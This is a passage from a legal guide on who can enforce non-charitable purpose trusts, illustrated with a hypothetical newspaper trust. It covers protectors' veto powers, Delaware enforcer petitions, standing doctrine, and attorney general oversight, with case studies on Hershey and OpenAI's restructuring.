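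The deeds required the protectors' consent but did not state how they should decide whether to give it. In January 2021 the trustees asked the Supreme Court of Bermuda to choose between two interpretations, summarised by 5 Stone Buildings (2026), the chambers of the protectors' barristers. Under the "Narrow Role", the protectors only check whether reasonable and properly informed trustees could have made the decision, much as a court would. Under the "Wider Role", they use their own judgment and may refuse consent even if the decision passes that test.

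Mr Justice Kawaley chose the Narrow Role in November 2021. He thought that the power to distribute the property belonged to the trustees and that the protectors' job was to see that they used it properly. He also thought that two independent decision-makers could reach a deadlock with no clear way to resolve it.

About three weeks later, Sir Michael Birt was finishing a judgment on the same question in Jersey. In *Piedmont*, the trustees of two family trusts had changed their plan for dividing the property after the protector refused to approve the first version. Birt held that protectors could use their own judgment. He reasoned that a settlor who wanted only a check on legality would appoint a lawyer, not a trusted friend, and that a protector who merely repeated the court's review would be almost redundant. For example, trustees might have rational grounds for paying a large sum to a young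 grandchild, but the payment could still be what the settlor appointed the protector to prevent.

Birt also said that the trustee makes the first decision and that a protector must not refuse every proposal except the one she prefers. She may often have to approve a plan she would not have chosen. He expected the trustee and protector to discuss their differences, and he left open whether a court could break a damaging deadlock.

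In February 2023, Bermuda's Court of Appeal held that *Piedmont* was wrong and kept the Narrow Role. Lady Justice Gloster described a protector as a watchdog and thought that a protector with an independent discretion would become the final decision-maker.

The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, reversed that decision on 19 March 2026. Briggs and Richards asked what limits the deed and the general law placed on the protectors, and rejected the idea that the settlor must have had one of two roles in mind. A person whose consent is necessary can normally refuse it for any reason held in good faith, as a landlord often can when a tenant asks to keep a pet. The X Trusts' protectors were fiduciaries, so they also had to avoid personal profit and conflicts of interest and use the veto for its proper purpose, which ruled out, for example, withholding consent to one decision to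 get their way on another. Within these limits, they could judge a proposal on its merits.

Other terms in the deeds supported the same reading. The protectors could give up their veto permanently, which would be a strange power for someone whose job was to stop unlawful conduct. If joint protectors disagreed, the trustees could go ahead after considering their views. That makes sense for a disagreement about whether an investment is good, but not for a warning that the trustees are about to break the law. The judges thought that a settlor who creates a veto accepts the possibility of deadlock. The trustees and protectors have a duty to look for common ground.

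Academic and professional opinion had mostly favoured this result. Only one of the six articles the judges listed on the point supported the Narrow Role, and it was co-written by a lawyer who had argued for that role in *Piedmont*.

The ruling affects many other trusts because the consent clauses were in standard form. Cayman Compass' *Privy Council ruling has major implications for Cayman's trusts* (2026) notes that the Privy Council is also the final court of appeal for the Cayman Islands. But a deed can still give the protector a narrower role, and Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse* (2026) stresses that the answer depends on the limits in each deed. A Delaware judge does not have to follow the decision but could find its reasoning persuasive.

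### Applying the cases to a trust without beneficiaries

All of these trusts had beneficiaries. McLean's was for one injured man, and the others were for families. So the judges did not have to decide what a protector should do when a trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries.

The approach to vetoes probably applies here too, because it depends on the words of the deed and not on who benefits. If the newspaper's deed requires the protector's consent to a sale and says nothing more, she can probably refuse because she thinks the rival would be a poor owner. Deadlock over a sale is less worrying, since the shares stay in the trust. It is more serious when the newspaper needs a decision, such as appointing a new director, so the deed should let a court or an independent arbitrator settle those disputes.

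The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to a purpose trust. Briggs and Richards described it as loyalty to the beneficiaries, not to the protector's own interests or the settlor's. In an earlier Jersey case, *In the Matter of the A and B Trusts* (2012), the court criticised a protector for seeing himself as the guardian of the settlors' wishes when his main duty was to the beneficiaries. In a purpose trust, the protector has to protect the settlor's stated purpose, but that does not require her to obey the settlor's later wishes. If the founder grows tired of the newspaper and privately asks her to approve the rich buyer, she should follow the deed.

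### Who supervises the supervisor?

A protector or enforcer may also betray the purpose. In an ordinary trust the beneficiaries can complain, but a purpose trust leaves two separate questions to answer: to whom the protector or enforcer owes the duty, and who can sue if they breach it.

The best view is probably that a protector owes her duties to the purpose itself. Section 808 already requires good faith towards "the purposes of the trust" as well as the beneficiaries' interests, and the duty towards the purposes still makes sense when there are no beneficiaries. The Missouri Court of Appeals thought Ponder might owe his duties to "the trust itself". Briggs and Richards add a more general reason, which is that a fiduciary's duty depends on the job that the person agreed to do. A protector who agreed to keep a newspaper independent should therefore use her powers for that aim. This gives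 a judge a standard to apply, but a purpose cannot sue, so somebody else must bring the claim.

A court can supervise the protector, sometimes even when the deed is meant to prevent it. In *Re an Application for Information about a Trust* (2013), a Bermuda protector who was also the main beneficiary refused to let another beneficiary see the accounts. Under the deed, he owed no fiduciary duty to anyone. The Court of Appeal still held that he had to use his power in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. The court relied heavily on a beneficiary's right to information, so its reasoning might not help a reporter at the newspaper. And a judge will usually learn about a bad protector only if someone with standing brings a case.

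The settlor is a natural candidate while alive. In Delaware she can sue to enforce the trust, and she can keep a power to dismiss the protector, as Wellin did. But she will eventually die, and before then she may change her mind about the purpose. A protector she can dismiss at will may find it hard to refuse her.

Supervision by another officeholder is the most practical long-term answer. The Cayman Islands lets a trustee or a second enforcer sue an enforcer who neglects a duty. Delaware lets one officeholder ask the court to remove another, and Morris Nichols counts advisers, including protectors, as officeholders. The founder can avoid an endless chain of supervisors by letting the protector and the enforcers challenge each other before a judge. This fails if they are friends or if the same buyer bribes them all, so different organisations should choose them.

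If a Delaware deed gives only the enforcers standing to sue, it should make an exception for claims against an enforcer. Otherwise the clause could prevent anyone else from suing the enforcers, who will not sue themselves. The deed should also provide a way to challenge a protector. Delaware's right for interested persons to petition for removal extends to enforcers but does not mention protectors, so a reporter who can challenge a corrupt enforcer may have no way to challenge a corrupt protector.

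For the newspaper, the founder could appoint a retired publisher as protector, whose only powers would be to veto sales and replace trustees. The press-freedom organisation could choose the publisher's successor. Under Delaware's 2026 changes, that power would make the organisation an officeholder, so it could ask the court to remove the publisher. If the publisher approved a sale to the rich buyer in return for a board seat, the enforcers could sue to stop the sale and, like the organisation, ask the court to remove him.

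## Asking a court to appoint or replace an enforcer

The newspaper can lose its enforcer even if the founder chose well. The retired editor may die before anyone agrees to succeed her, or stop answering letters. Some deeds never named an enforcer. In each case, someone has to ask a court to appoint one.

### Who petitions and what the petition must show

In Delaware, that court is the Court of Chancery. The petitioner needs an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest", and the deed can bar petitions. A living founder is the natural petitioner. A trustee can probably petition too, because a legal duty to carry out the purpose is more than a general public interest. The Delaware Code lets the court appoint a trustee when "those interested in the trust" petition for it or during a case already before the court, and a judge could do the same for enforcers.

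The petitioner should show that the trust is a purpose trust, that the office of enforcer is vacant, that they have an interest that gives them standing, and that the deed allows the petition. They do not have to prove that the trustees did anything wrong, because the vacancy is the reason for the appointment. The new enforcer can investigate the trustees afterwards.

A death or a written resignation is easy to prove. If the editor has stopped responding, the petitioner should write to her about the proposed sale and ask her to say by a fixed date whether she will act. Failure to reply is evidence that she is unwilling to serve, but a refusal to sue is not if she gives reasons for it.

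If the deed requires an enforcer and lets a journalists' union choose one, the petitioner should first notify the union of the vacancy. Under section 3327A of the Delaware Code, the union counts as having declined if it does nothing for 60 days. The petitioner can then tell the court that the deed's procedure has failed.

The trustees could sell the newspaper within those 60 days. In an emergency, the petitioner should ask for an interim enforcer at once, because a person who may petition for an enforcer does not clearly have standing to stop the sale herself. The trustees may respond by appointing a friend as enforcer. While the founder is alive, she and the trustees can do this by modifying the deed, and the petitioner would then have to ask the court to remove the friend.

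### Whom to propose and what the order should say

Delaware's statute sets no qualifications for an enforcer. The court could appoint the petitioner, but the trustees will object if she already has a quarrel with them. A trusts lawyer or the press-freedom organisation would be easier to accept. The petitioner should propose two or three candidates who have agreed in writing to serve, and disclose their fees and any ties to the trustees or the buyer.

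The order matters as much as the name, because the deed may give a court-appointed enforcer few practical rights.

| Subject | What to request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every power the deed gives an enforcer, including exclusive standing | The trustees might argue that exclusive standing belonged to the editor personally |
| Loyalty | The appointee's written promise to act as a fiduciary | The deed may have made the office non-fiduciary |
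| Papers | The deed, its amendments, and the accounts and minutes since the last active enforcer, within 14 days; updates every quarter | The worst decisions may date from the vacancy |
| Advice | Permission to ask the court for directions | The appointee can check a doubtful step before spending money on it |
| Pay | An hourly rate, a yearly cap, an indemnity and a named source of money | A trust that owns only shares may have no cash |
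| Succession | A named substitute | Nobody has to file a second petition |

Section 3556 does not mention pay. Oregon's section on animal trusts, in PocketLaw's *UTC 408. Pet trust*, allows a court-appointed enforcer reasonable compensation from the trust's assets. A Delaware petitioner can cite it as a model. At ten hours a month and $400 an hour, the newspaper's enforcer would cost $48,000 a year, excluding the cost of any lawsuit.

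Cayman law is a useful model for the terms on advice and indemnity. *Enforcers Are Blessed*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, explains that a Cayman enforcer has a trustee's rights to protection and indemnity and can ask the court for advice.

### What animal trusts reveal about the threshold

Animal trusts reach court more often than other purpose trusts and have the clearest rules on who may ask for an enforcer. Section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, as enacted in the Maine Legislature's *Trust for care of animal*, lets "a person having an interest in the welfare of the animal" ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer.

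Delaware's version is narrower than Maine's. Since August 2006, the Delaware Code's *Trust for care of an animal* (2006) has required an interest in the animal's welfare "other than a general public interest", the same phrase as in section 3556. If a trust pays for a mare's care, a neighbour who has fed her for years should qualify in both states. A stranger who loves horses might have an argument in Maine, but the extra words seem to exclude him in Delaware.

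The decisions give little help in drawing that line. The best-known dispute, over Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog, was about how much money the dog needed. A 2013 commentary on the Massachusetts statute, *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 408*, lists appointing an enforcer as one of several court powers, along with reducing an excessive fund, moving the property to another trustee, and making orders to carry out the settlor's intent. No court seems to have explained what "a general public interest" means in either Delaware section.

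The interest must be in the "declared purpose", so a bank that lent money to the newspaper does not qualify just because it wants repayment. "Other than" suggests that the interest must be of a different kind, so a reader who merely cares more than her neighbours may not qualify.

### The special-interest doctrine in charity law

Charity law has a longer record on a similar question. The attorney general normally enforces a charitable trust, but most American courts also let a person with a "special interest" sue. Halbach reviewed these cases in *Standing To Enforce Trusts* (2008) while drafting a restatement of American trust law for the American Law Institute.

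He treats *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990) as the leading case. A trust ran a free home in Georgetown, Washington, D.C., for "aged and indigent Widows". The trustees asked a court for permission to close it and use the money at a home elsewhere. Several widows who might have been eligible to live there tried to oppose the plan. The trial court found that they had no standing, but the appeal court reversed.

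The appeal court worried that if every possible resident could sue, the trustees might face one lawsuit after another. It therefore required that the group be small and distinct enough to have an interest different from the public's, and that the complaint concern a threat to the whole group rather than the trustees' ordinary choices between applicants. Closing the home was such a threat, but a widow who had simply lost her place to someone else would probably not have been allowed to sue.

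A Delaware judge could apply this reasoning to purpose trusts, although the comparison is uncertain. A successful charity plaintiff can sue the trustees directly, while a successful Delaware petitioner gets only an enforcer, who may decide not to sue, so the risk of repeated lawsuits is lower. A charity also has an attorney general to protect it, while a purpose trust may have nobody. Both differences favour a more generous test in Delaware.

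Courts relax their rules for charities partly because the public has a stake in charities, but the founder of a private trust may have wanted to keep outsiders away. Courts also disagree about the charity doctrine, and Halbach lists Massachusetts and Wyoming decisions that rejected it.

### Five possible petitioners

A reporter employed by the newspaper has the best claim, because the paper's independence protects her daily work and the newsroom is a small, distinct group. She should base her petition on the threat to that independence, since a complaint about her own lost promotion would look like the individual grievances that worried the court in *Hooker*. A printing plant employee worried only about his wages has a weaker case, because secure jobs are not the declared purpose.

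A donor's claim to standing depends on the size of the gift and who received it. Charity law traditionally denied standing even to the person who created the trust, a rule that Halbach finds counterintuitive. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), a New York court said there is "no substitute for a donor" in enforcing the terms of a gift. Halbach would allow only major contributors to sue. Someone who supplied a quarter of the trust's money should therefore qualify in Delaware, while someone who gave $20 probably would not. A gift to the newspaper company supports standing less strongly than a gift to the trust, because the donor may have expected only that the company would spend it on journalism.

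A research institute that studies press independence may not have standing merely because it shares the trust's aim. In *In re Public Benevolent Trust* (2005), an Indiana court refused standing to an animal-welfare coalition, despite a statute that gave standing to people with an interest in a charitable trust's benefits or administration. In 2006, a Pennsylvania court refused standing to an association made up mainly of Milton Hershey School alumni. Expertise and commitment did not give either group a special interest. The institute would have a much stronger case if the deed named it as a recipient of grants. Delaware's rule that payments alone do not make someone a beneficiary would not prevent it from petitioning, because a petitioner does not have to be a beneficiary.

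A subscriber's petition will probably fail, because anyone can subscribe and thousands of readers could file the same petition. The result might change if the trust's purpose described a particular group of customers, such as the residents of an island that has no other newspaper. Halbach gives a similar example, a charity that pays medical costs for a town's needy residents, and thinks a resident who qualifies for help should be able to stop the trustees from diverting the money.

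A citizen who fears that a captured newspaper would damage local democracy has the weakest claim, because that fear is close to the definition of a general public interest. Her best precedent is *Kapiolani Park Preservation Society v. City of Honolulu* (1988). The city was the trustee of a public park, and the attorney general had sided with the city over an alleged breach of trust. The Hawaii Supreme Court allowed members of the public to sue because otherwise nobody could have protected the park. A purpose trust without an enforcer has the same problem, but Delaware's statute expressly excludes the interest the Hawaii plaintiffs relied on.

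A citizen facing a more specific harm would have a better argument. In *Grabowski v. City of Bristol* (2001), a Connecticut court allowed neighbouring landowners to enforce restrictions on a city's property. If a purpose trust existed to keep a chemical plant safe, a family living beside the plant could use the same reasoning.

### Removing an enforcer who will not act

A person with the same interest can petition in Delaware to remove an enforcer. The petition can target someone who has only been nominated, so a reporter doesn't have to wait for the buyer's business partner to take office. Section 3556 lists no grounds for removal, and a judge would probably borrow those in section 3327, which include being unwilling or unable to do the job properly.

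A petitioner needs facts to support those grounds. In *du Pont v. Wilmington Trust*, a beneficiary asked the trustee to resign in 2016. When it refused, he asked the court to replace it with Charles Schwab's trust company or another suitable trustee. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his petition under section 3327(3) before trial. A petition against an enforcer should therefore include the warnings she received, her replies, and the decisions she did not challenge.

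A good enforcer can also be removed under section 3327. One ground for removal is hostility between officeholders that endangers the trust's efficient administration, and trustees are officeholders who can petition for removal. An enforcer who sues them will almost certainly become unpopular with them. The deed should state that a lawsuit brought in good faith does not count as hostility.

The petitioner should ask the court to remove the enforcer and appoint a replacement in a single order. Mondaq's *Royal Court of Guernsey Adopts Jersey's Approach* describes beneficiaries who wanted a protector removed without replacement, because the deed let only her choose her successor and they distrusted her choice. They could manage without a protector because they had rights of their own, but a purpose trust that loses its only enforcer may have nobody left who can sue.

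### When trustees must go to court

In Jersey and the Cayman Islands, trustees must act on a vacancy themselves, so the law does not depend on outsiders to report it. The Cayman rule first allows 30 days for the office to be filled under the deed's procedure, according to *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*, a handbook by the law firm Carey Olsen.

Under the *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984*, a trustee must seek a replacement once it has "reason to believe" that the enforcer is unwilling, unfit or unable to act, and it does not need proof. The court can order an applicant's costs to be paid from the trust property. Most claims for breach of trust in Jersey expire after 21 years at the latest, even if the office of enforcer was empty for much of that time, so a long delay in replacing an enforcer can cause claims to be lost.

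Trustees may be reluctant to report an enforcer who leaves them alone. Mondaq's *When Must a Trustee Apply to Remove a Protector* discusses a Jersey ruling that trustees must sometimes ask a court to remove a protector. According to the article, it is hard to imagine a more awkward obligation, and the duty is likely to arise much more often in Cayman STAR trusts.

### Finding out that the office is empty

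An outsider can petition only if she knows the trust exists. She also needs to know its purpose, whether its deed bars petitions, and whether anyone is serving as enforcer. The trustees may be the only people who know this.

Even officials who supervise charities have this difficulty. Halbach quotes a senior lawyer in the California attorney general's office who asked, "How are we going to find out?" and explained that her office depended on someone reporting a problem.

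The reporter can begin with the newspaper's statements about its ownership and then ask the trustees, in writing, for the enforcer's name and the clauses on enforcement. If they refuse, she can attach her letter to the petition and ask the judge to order them to produce those clauses, confidentially if necessary. Their refusal gives the judge a reason to ask whether the office of enforcer is vacant, though it does not prove that it is. She still takes a financial risk, because the clauses may show that the deed bars her petition.

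The founder can prevent most of this with a short addition to the deed. The trustees should publish the enforcer's name on the newspaper's website and notify the journalists' union and the press-freedom organisation within a week of any vacancy. Both organisations should receive the enforcement clauses when the trust begins, so they know what they can ask a court to do.

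## Checking whether an attorney general or anyone else can step in

If the newspaper's only enforcer has died and the deed bars petitions for a new one, the reporters might send the deed to the state attorney general. An attorney general can sue the trustees of a charity, but the newspaper trust is not one, so the office will probably reply that it has no power to act.

### Why the attorney general's power stops at charities

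A charitable trust usually has no definite beneficiaries either. The law treats the public as the beneficiary, and in most American states the attorney general represents the public in court. Halbach calls this authority "primary" because anyone else who sues to enforce a charitable trust must normally make the attorney general a party. A private person can also ask to sue in the attorney general's name, as a "relator", but the attorney general can refuse, control the lawsuit or end it.

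This reasoning does not extend to a trust to feed a dead man's mare, because the public has no claim to what the trust provides. A newspaper's independence matters more to the public, but many private businesses also matter to the public, and no official supervises their owners' promises on its behalf.

The Uniform Trust Code follows the same division. Section 110 gives a purpose trust's enforcer the rights of a qualified beneficiary, but it gives the attorney general those rights only in a charitable trust run mainly in the attorney general's state. Section 409 mentions no public official. Since section 110 covers both kinds of trust, the omission looks deliberate.

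Delaware's section 3556 does not mention the attorney general either. Anyone who petitions for a new enforcer must have an interest "other than a general public interest", and an attorney general represents the general public interest. The founder could name the attorney general as enforcer in the deed, but the attorney general could decline and may lack legal authority to accept.

### What makes a purpose charitable

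The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* has a short list of charitable purposes, covering any "religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational purpose". The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that many judges follow, also includes the relief of poverty, the promotion of health and other purposes that benefit the community. It sets no fixed standard for community benefit because communities' interests change with time and place.

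A charitable trust must also be exclusively charitable. The gift in *Morice* failed this test because its terms covered more than charity.

A purpose that includes private profit normally fails the test because a charitable trust's purposes must be exclusively charitable. A charity may own a profitable company if the profits go to the charitable purpose. The Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school in Florida, owns the *Tampa Bay Times*. But if the newspaper founder's deed directs the trustees to protect the paper's independence and to earn a good return for her children, part of the purpose is private, and the trust as a whole is probably not charitable.

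Leaving out the children may not be enough, because a trust "to keep the newspaper independent" could still mainly benefit the company and its other shareholders. A trust that owns the shares and spends all its income on training journalists is much more likely to count as educational.

Some founders could meet the test for charitable status but prefer not to. A charity cannot pay dividends to the founder's family, and US tax law generally limits how much of a business a private foundation may own. Founders who choose a non-charitable trust avoid those limits but give up the attorney general as an enforcer.

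### Hershey: stopping a sale

Milton Hershey put control of his chocolate company into a trust for a Pennsylvania school for needy children. In July 2002 the public learned that the trustees planned to sell the company so that the school's wealth would no longer depend on one business. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, asked a court to stop them, arguing that a sale could harm the town of Hershey, where the company was the main employer. About six weeks after the news broke, the court forbade any sale without its approval. The trustees then turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, and gave up the plan.

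If the newspaper trust were a charity, its reporters would want their own attorney general to act as quickly as Fisher did, though it is disputed whether he helped the school. Halbach quotes two law professors, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, who called the intervention counterproductive. They put the losses caused by the trust's charitable form at about $850 million.

The estimate does not count what the town might have lost, but the children's interest in a larger and safer fund still differed from the town's interest in keeping its factories. An attorney general who represents the public may give the town's interest more weight than the settlor did.

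### OpenAI: conditions on a restructuring

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit corporation is not a trust, but the attorney general has a similar role. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also had authority because the state's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

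OpenAI first proposed ending its nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to change the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public benefit.

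The table lists terms from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and their weaknesses. Several of the weaknesses come from the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan.

| Term | What it protects | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The mission's influence over the board | All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board in November 2025; a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in a year |
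| Directors may consider only the mission in safety and security matters | Safety decisions from pressure for profit | Other decisions, such as lobbying, fall outside the rule |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of an AI model | The public from a dangerous product | A document that OpenAI has not published apparently sets out the committee's full powers |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission | The attorney general's chance to act first | Releasing a new model requires no such notice |
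| Senior company staff meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee do so twice a year | A regular flow of information | The office still depends largely on what OpenAI discloses |
| The nonprofit pays the reasonable cost of reviewing changes that require notice | The state's budget | It does not cover other investigations |

Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a court in San Francisco will hear disputes about it. A purpose trust's enforcer would want similar provisions for notice, information, money and access to a court.

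Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business "is illusory". He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain still considered the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan.

Weissman questions whether the directors will use their powers. The attorneys general can address this, because the directors owe duties to the mission and may breach them by doing nothing. For example, an attorney general could sue if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But this supervision covers only the nonprofit's directors and the promises OpenAI made to the two states, so not every decision by the company becomes a question of charity law.

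### Small offices and political pressure

Most charities never receive this much attention. A survey published in 2016 by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School found that state charity offices together had the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time person. The United States has roughly a million public charities, or about 2,800 for each staff member.

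Few of those offices could carry out a review like Delaware's review of OpenAI, which took just over a year. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help.

Halbach also lists limited information, competing duties and "real-world influences" among the weaknesses of public enforcement. Fisher was running for governor when he opposed the Hershey sale, which was deeply unpopular in the town. Attorneys general can also do too little. Halbach says official inaction had devastating consequences at the Bishop Estate, a large charitable trust in Hawaii.

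### Settlors and donors who sue over charities

Private claimants, who can include the settlor as well as people with a special interest, can make up for some of this. The older American rule barred settlors from suing, but section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code and, since 2012, the Third Restatement allow it.

Donors are in a stronger position if they attached conditions to their gifts. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and complained that UCLA had not appointed a qualified person. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but a California appeal court let the donor's case go ahead.

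Elon Musk relied on that decision when he sued OpenAI and two of its other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in August 2024. He had helped found the nonprofit and given it about $38 million, and he accused the defendants of turning a charity into a for-profit business.

In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's standing depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. In a January 2026 order, published as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a settlor because California courts follow the Third Restatement. She also found that he had a special interest. He had kept a right to advise on how his money was used, and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to it.

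OpenAI objected that Musk had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money but takes the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge held that Musk still had standing because he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that the opposite rule would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

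The order did not decide whether a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI denied that the gifts had those terms, and the judge left the dispute for trial. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the two sides also argued about a statute that, on Musk's reading, lets a donor sue a charity that solicited a gift and misused it.

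On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it reached none of these questions. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she dismissed the claim for breach of charitable trust as untimely under a three-year limit.

Musk sued in time only if he did not know, and had no reason to know, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. He had argued that OpenAI changed gradually and that he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023. But Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit arm in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

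Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was no finding on the alleged breach of trust. No appeal court appears to have ruled since, so the January order remains the latest decision on who may enforce OpenAI's charitable promises. The order is a federal trial judge's reading of California law, which a Delaware judge does not have to follow. It also does not help someone who donates to a non-charitable trust.

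The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the result as evidence that private individuals can't be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's duties. The timing supports that view, since the attorneys general reviewed the restructuring before it happened and changed its terms, while Musk's lawsuit took 21 months and produced no decision on whether anyone had broken a promise. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which matters when a charity changes slowly.

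### Bermuda's last-resort rule

Bermuda gives its attorney general a role in non-charitable trusts too. Under section 12B of the Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989, the Supreme Court of Bermuda can make an order to enforce a purpose trust if one of these people applies:

- a person appointed by or under the trust to enforce it;
- the settlor, unless the deed provides otherwise;
- a trustee;
- anyone else who, in the court's view, has a sufficient interest in enforcing the trust.

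The attorney general may apply after satisfying the court that none of these people is able and willing to do so.

If the newspaper trust were in Bermuda, the reporters could themselves try to show a sufficient interest and sue the trustees. If they could not afford to sue, they could ask the attorney general to apply. They would need to explain why nobody else would act, perhaps with a letter from the enforcer refusing to sue and evidence that the founder had died.

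Jersey's attorney general can act without waiting for everyone else to decline. That allows a faster response but makes it easier for the state to intervene in a trust that already has a competent enforcer. In both places the attorney general has a power but no duty to act, and may never hear about the problem.

| Claimant | Charitable trust in most US states | Delaware purpose trust | Bermuda purpose trust |
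|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | No express right | If nobody else is able and willing |
| Settlor | Yes under section 405(c); no under the older rule | Yes, though exclusive standing may prevent it | Yes, unless the deed provides otherwise |
| Co-trustee | Yes | Can at least seek another trustee's removal | Yes |
| Person with a special interest | Usually | Can petition for an enforcer, unless the deed bars it | If the court finds the interest sufficient |
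| Ordinary member of the public | No | No | Probably not |

A founder who likes Bermuda's rule can choose Bermuda law when she writes the deed, but a reporter who discovers a problem years later has to work with the law the founder chose.

### Arguing that the trust is really a charity

A deed's label does not determine whether a trust is charitable. The reporters could send the deed to the attorney general and argue that the purpose is educational and that no private person profits from it. They should include the trust's accounts if they have them, because a record of spending on scholarships or public lectures would help.

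If a court agreed, section 3556 would not govern the trust, because it covers only non-charitable purposes, and the trustees could hardly use its exclusive-standing rule to keep out the attorney general. The trustees would argue that the purpose is not charitable because the founder chose a purpose trust, never sought a charity's tax exemption and allowed the company to pay dividends to other shareholders. They would probably win if the court looked only at the deed's wording, "to keep the newspaper independent".

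The founder can prepare a better argument for involving the attorney general by creating a second, charitable trust. Suppose it owns 5% of the newspaper's shares and uses the dividends to pay for the reporting fellowship. The attorney general could supervise its trustees, who could use their rights as shareholders to inspect the company's records or sue its directors. The attorney general would still have no power over the main trust, but would have a reason to take an interest in the newspaper.

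Naming a charity as the default taker would also give the attorney general an interest to protect. But like any default taker, the charity would gain most if the newspaper trust failed.

### Consumer law and company law

Consumer law applies whether or not a trust is charitable. If the newspaper advertises that "an independent trust protects our journalism" after the trustees hand control of its coverage to an advertiser, it may be deceiving its readers. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can sue over deceptive advertising.

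A consumer case protects people who relied on the statement. A court could order refunds or penalties and forbid the company to repeat the statement. The company could comply by deleting the sentence from its website, and the advertiser would keep control. The threat of a case works best while the newspaper still wants to make the claim.

Company law gives rights mainly to shareholders. If the newspaper is a Delaware public benefit corporation, shareholders who together own at least 2% of its shares can sue the directors for failing to balance the public benefit against profit. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if they make up less than 2%. This right doesn't help when the trustees own every share and support what the directors are doing. The founder can give the press-freedom organisation 2% of the shares so that it can sue too.

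Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers. A judge would be unlikely to close a newspaper over a dispute about its independence, and closing it would defeat the purpose anyway.

### Should a public official have standing?

Gillen proposes that Canadian law let the Crown (the government) enforce every kind of express trust in situations listed in a statute. Settlors could still name their own enforcers. He argues that the law could then drop several special rules for charities, including the requirement that their purposes be exclusively charitable. A trust that mixed public benefit with private profit would no longer lose public enforcement for that reason alone.

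The case for some form of outside enforcement is strongest when a trust controls something many people depend on. Modern statutes validate the kind of large private fund that worried the judge in *Astor*, and a trust deed under Delaware law can still leave nobody outside the trust able to enforce its purpose.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Offices with less than one full-time lawyer cannot monitor thousands of private trusts, but they would not need to if they acted only when everyone else had failed to act. The trust could pay for the work, as OpenAI's nonprofit must pay for some of California's work. A minimum trust size would keep the attorney general out of disputes over small trusts, such as those for horses or gravestones.

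The objection about private property is more serious. A founder who follows the law and pays tax on her money may reasonably want no official involved in how her trustees use it. But she has asked the courts to recognise a fund that no beneficiary can control and that in some states can last forever. Letting an official ask a judge to hold the trustees to the terms she set interferes with their freedom more than with hers. That would change if the official could argue for other aims, as Fisher arguably did when he defended the town's economy.

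Politics is the hardest problem, particularly when the trust owns a newspaper. An attorney general who is running for governor could investigate the trustees of a paper that has criticised the campaign. Even a weak case could force them to hand over documents and spend money on lawyers. The threat of an investigation might damage the paper's independence more than the trustees' neglect would.

A narrower power would avoid much of this danger. The attorney general could tell the Court of Chancery that a large purpose trust has no working enforcer and ask it to appoint one, but could not sue the trustees or choose the appointee. Trustees would have to report a vacancy to the attorney general's office within 30 days, and the trust deed could not exclude the procedure. The new enforcer would decide whether to sue. This would give Delaware a safeguard close to the Cayman Islands' rule on vacancies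 without giving a politician control over the lawsuit.

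## Bringing a claim against the trustees

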